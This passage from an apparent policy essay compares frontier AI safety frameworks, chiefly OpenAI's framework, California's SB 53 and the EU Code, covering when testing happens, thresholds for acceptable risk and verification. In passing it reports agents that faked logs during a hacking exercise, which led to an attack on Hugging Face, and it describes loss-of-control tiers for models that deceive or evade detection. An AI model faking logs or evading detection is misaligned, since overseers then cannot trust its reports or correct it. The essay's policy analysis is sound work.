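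Those breakouts also show a limit of assessment before release, because in July the danger came from the testing itself. OpenAI's framework, published two months before the attack on Hugging Face, applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases" internally. It allows for assessment during development but places its main tests before deployment. METR's November template would start assessment when pre-training begins and repeat lighter tests before a model gets new tools, which seems better suited to this kind of accident.

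The attack would also have been hard to place in OpenAI's tiers. Tier 1 for loss of control describes a model that deceives people only in narrow situations, when strongly prompted to. Tier 2 describes one that reliably avoids detection across many kinds of test. Agents that faked some of their logs during a hacking exercise and were later caught appear to fall between the two. OpenAI acknowledges most of these tiers are still exploratory.

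### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

Developers choose their own limits under both SB 53 and the Code, but only the Code requires them to justify a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework adopts this stricter rule. The company won't deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable. It also promises to record why it accepted a risk and when that reasoning might no longer hold.

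The document doesn't say what level is acceptable. OpenAI considers the tiers, the safeguards, the scale and probability of harm and a safety margin, then makes a "holistic judgment". The company is fairly strict in one respect, because it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a higher tier when it couldn't rule that out. But two careful readers of the document could disagree about whether a 1 percent yearly chance of a mass poisoning would stop a release.

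OpenAI isn't unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every provider below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the provider's thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. California can penalize a company for failing to follow its framework, but the state would struggle to prove that a company broke a vague threshold or that its holistic judgment was wrong.

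People who have studied SB 53 disagree about how well anyone can check these judgments. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and others say the law relies on companies to design their own risk practices but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 seems to support this objection. The state receives summaries and incident reports, but the law doesn't require anyone to go into a company and repeat its tests. Illinois's audits will come closer to verification when they start in 2028.

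The Carnegie report treats how much detail frameworks should contain as a choice California still has to make. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and says the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Several people who worked on the report have since joined organizations it concerns. One writer went to Anthropic, another went to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser went to OpenAI. They know the subject well, but some now have an interest in how strictly the state reads the frameworks.

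*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The manipulation example partly supports him, because if a statute had fixed a test for persuasion in 2023, that test might be useless by now. But flexible rules also allowed OpenAI to publish a framework with no test for manipulation, so transparency works only if someone reads the framework and objects.

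The Commission's requests for information and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack seem to focus more on how carefully companies tested their models than on which risks they chose to assess. A regulator could also ask about the choice of risks, for instance by requiring OpenAI to explain why it listed no systemic risks beyond the specified four.

California may also take some decisions away from developers. Newsom's November proposal includes baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*. A baseline for biological risk would be fairly easy to write, because the leading companies already describe that danger in similar terms. A baseline for loss of control would be much harder to write while OpenAI still calls most of its own tiers exploratory.
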